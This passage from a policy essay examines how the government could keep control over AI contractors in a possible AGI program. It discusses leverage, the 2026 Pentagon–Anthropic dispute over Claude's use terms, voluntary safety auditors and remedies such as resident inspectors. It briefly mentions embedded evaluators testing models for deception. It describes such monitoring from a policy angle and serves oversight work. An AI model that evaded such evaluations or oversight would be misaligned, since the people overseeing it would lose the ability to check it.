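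Contracting officers can also act quickly if the contract includes the FAR's standard stop-work clause, which lets them halt all or part of the work for up to 90 days. They could still use it in a fast-moving program, but someone in the government would have to follow the work closely enough to know when.

### Dependence on one or two suppliers

Officials can normally end a contract and hire someone else. But if only one or two companies could do the work, officials who rejected a result or dismissed the contractor would delay their own program. The company would know this, and might reasonably expect them to give way.

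The government would be in a stronger position if it owned the model, the training code and the records of past experiments, because a second company could take over the work. Keeping two companies at work throughout would also give officials another opinion on technical questions, but it would cost more and expose the program's secrets to more people.

There are also fewer staff to manage these relationships after the workforce cuts of 2025. The law firm blog Inside Government Contracts reports that the Pentagon's contract audit agency repeatedly asked for exemptions from the hiring freeze, warning that less auditing could lead to more noncompliance and financial losses. The blog also predicts that some short-staffed offices will come under pressure to rely more on contractors.

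### What officials could still do

The company's power has limits. In this example the government owns the site and the computers, and it pays the bills. A contracting officer can reject work that does not meet the contract's terms and require the company to redo it, often for no additional fee. The government can usually terminate a contract simply because doing so is in its interest. Congress can attach conditions to the money, and a company that wants future contracts has good reason to cooperate.

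The Energy Secretary would also have to authorize the management and operating contract personally, and other named officials would approve the main decisions. An official who might have to defend a model's release at a congressional hearing has a strong reason to ask questions before approving it.

Threatening to withhold payment gives officials limited leverage. Contracts for research and for running laboratories usually reimburse the contractor's allowable costs, even if an honest effort fails. Officials can mainly reduce the fee, which may not matter much to an AI company with a large commercial business. The powers to stop work, control access to the computers and keep the finished model probably give officials more leverage.

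### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic fought over who decides how the military may use Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had been using versions of Claude made for national security since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

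Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

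Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The department canceled its contracts with the company but required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts have so far disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She also noted that the department was free to choose another AI vendor. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions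 and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority did not require hostile intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still pending in November.

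Neither court based its ruling on the ban on contracting out reserved work. Both sides said that military decisions belonged to the government, and the company's restrictions were only terms in a contract. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce those terms technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The company could refuse to sell on the department's terms, but it was not secretly making decisions that an official then signed. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about whether officials would obey the ban.

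The Anthropic case is better evidence about leverage. The company's main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company presented evidence that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The government's strongest threat therefore came from outside the contract. The blog Notice & Comment points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

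The department's conduct also suggests that it depended somewhat on Anthropic. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, yet he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and his department kept negotiating after it announced the ban on Anthropic. By August the government was discussing work with the company's newer Mythos model. In an AGI program with fewer alternatives, officials might find it harder to carry out such a threat.

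Even strong leverage would not give officials the knowledge to judge whether a company was right about its model. If that leverage made suppliers decide that warning officials about a model's limits was too risky, officials would have formal control of the decision but less of the information they needed to make it well.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

A voluntary White House accord offers a partial model for watching a contractor from inside. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. The companies also promised minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board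 committee review their compliance by the same date.

These deadlines are useful, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies choose and hire the auditors, much as agencies make their own determinations under the FAR. The auditors will monitor models, whereas the ban concerns whether officials or contractors make the government's decisions.

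Embedded evaluators work inside a company temporarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. Its terms show what a government version should copy or avoid. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. In an AGI program, unreleased models would probably be the most important ones to assess.

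Other terms are better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report publicly which requests for access the company refused. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government version could send the unredacted report to the inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee the program.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR reported that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI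 has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The auditors and evaluators can't order a company to stop a training run or make an agency take a decision back from a contractor, but they could help officials and Congress discover a problem sooner. To check compliance with the ban, they would also need to know who at the agency approved each decision, what that person read and whether that person ever rejected a recommendation.

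### Proposals for a government AGI project

The best-known proposals for a government AGI project do not seem to mention the ban. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress set up a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI and give the executive branch broad, multiyear authority to contract with AI, cloud and data center companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the national security agencies would eventually run such a project, perhaps with the AI companies as defense contractors.

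The omission is understandable in general proposals, and the ban would apply to ordinary service contracts anyway. But Congress could write "broad" contracting authority that encourages agreements outside the FAR, which the ban probably would not cover. A detailed proposal should therefore list the decisions that only officials may make under any kind of agreement the program uses.

### Comparing the remedies

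The six main remedies would fix different problems, and several depend on one another.

| Remedy | What it would mainly fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A statute naming the reserved decisions | Doubts about which decisions and agreements the ban covers | Officials who lack the expertise to decide |
| Certification by a named official | Unclear responsibility | Uninformed signatures |
| A condition on funding | The lack of consequences for the agency | Pressure on Congress to waive it |
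| Resident inspectors | Slow reviews and changes after the award | The difficulty of recruiting experts |
| An inspector general with full access | Secrecy inside the government | No power to order changes |
| A limited right to sue | Agencies that never seriously considered the question | Most secret programs and later changes |

A statute could settle the cases that the FAR's lists leave unclear, such as who approves a very large training run. It could also cover licenses and other transaction agreements. Congress would have to describe the decisions by their effects, because a list tied to today's methods would soon be out of date.

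Certification works best when the people who sign must explain their reasons. In the nuclear weapons program, for example, the heads of the three weapons laboratories, all contractors, assess the weapons' safety and reliability each year, and their reports must reach the President unchanged. An AGI program could require the company's chief scientist to report his or her doubts in the same way, with a government official then certifying the decision separately. This would make warnings harder to suppress, although it would not make the official an expert.

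A funding condition would have more force than Policy Letter 11-01. Congress could forbid the agency to spend money on training runs above a certain size until it had enough qualified employees to supervise them. In GAO's view, an official who spends money for a purpose Congress has prohibited violates the Antideficiency Act. The Act requires a report to Congress and provides criminal penalties for knowing violations. The condition would also push Congress to pay for the staff, which ordinary enforcement of the ban does not.

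**Resident inspectors** would help most with speed. The Energy Department already stations federal employees, called facility representatives, at its hazardous nuclear facilities, where they watch the contractors' daily work and have authority to stop it. Similar inspectors at an AGI cluster could notice when the company began making decisions reserved for the government. They might grow too close to the company, so the department should rotate them.

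An inspector general with full access could examine officials as well as the contractor, which matters because senior officials may want the contractor to make the decisions. But inspectors general mostly recommend changes, and the President can remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

**A limited right to sue** would do the least in a secret program. Outsiders would seldom see the agency's determination, and judges might hesitate to interfere. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it heard the case, citing the danger of judges managing how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Anthropic also waited more than five months for its first final ruling. The right would be more useful in an unclassified program, before the work began.

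Resident inspectors backed by a statute look like the strongest combination, because the inspectors could see decisions as they happened and the statute would specify which ones to protect. A funding condition would give the agency a reason to hire the inspectors. Congress would also have to exempt their jobs from hiring freezes, because otherwise a freeze could halt the program and lawmakers would soon face demands to drop the condition.
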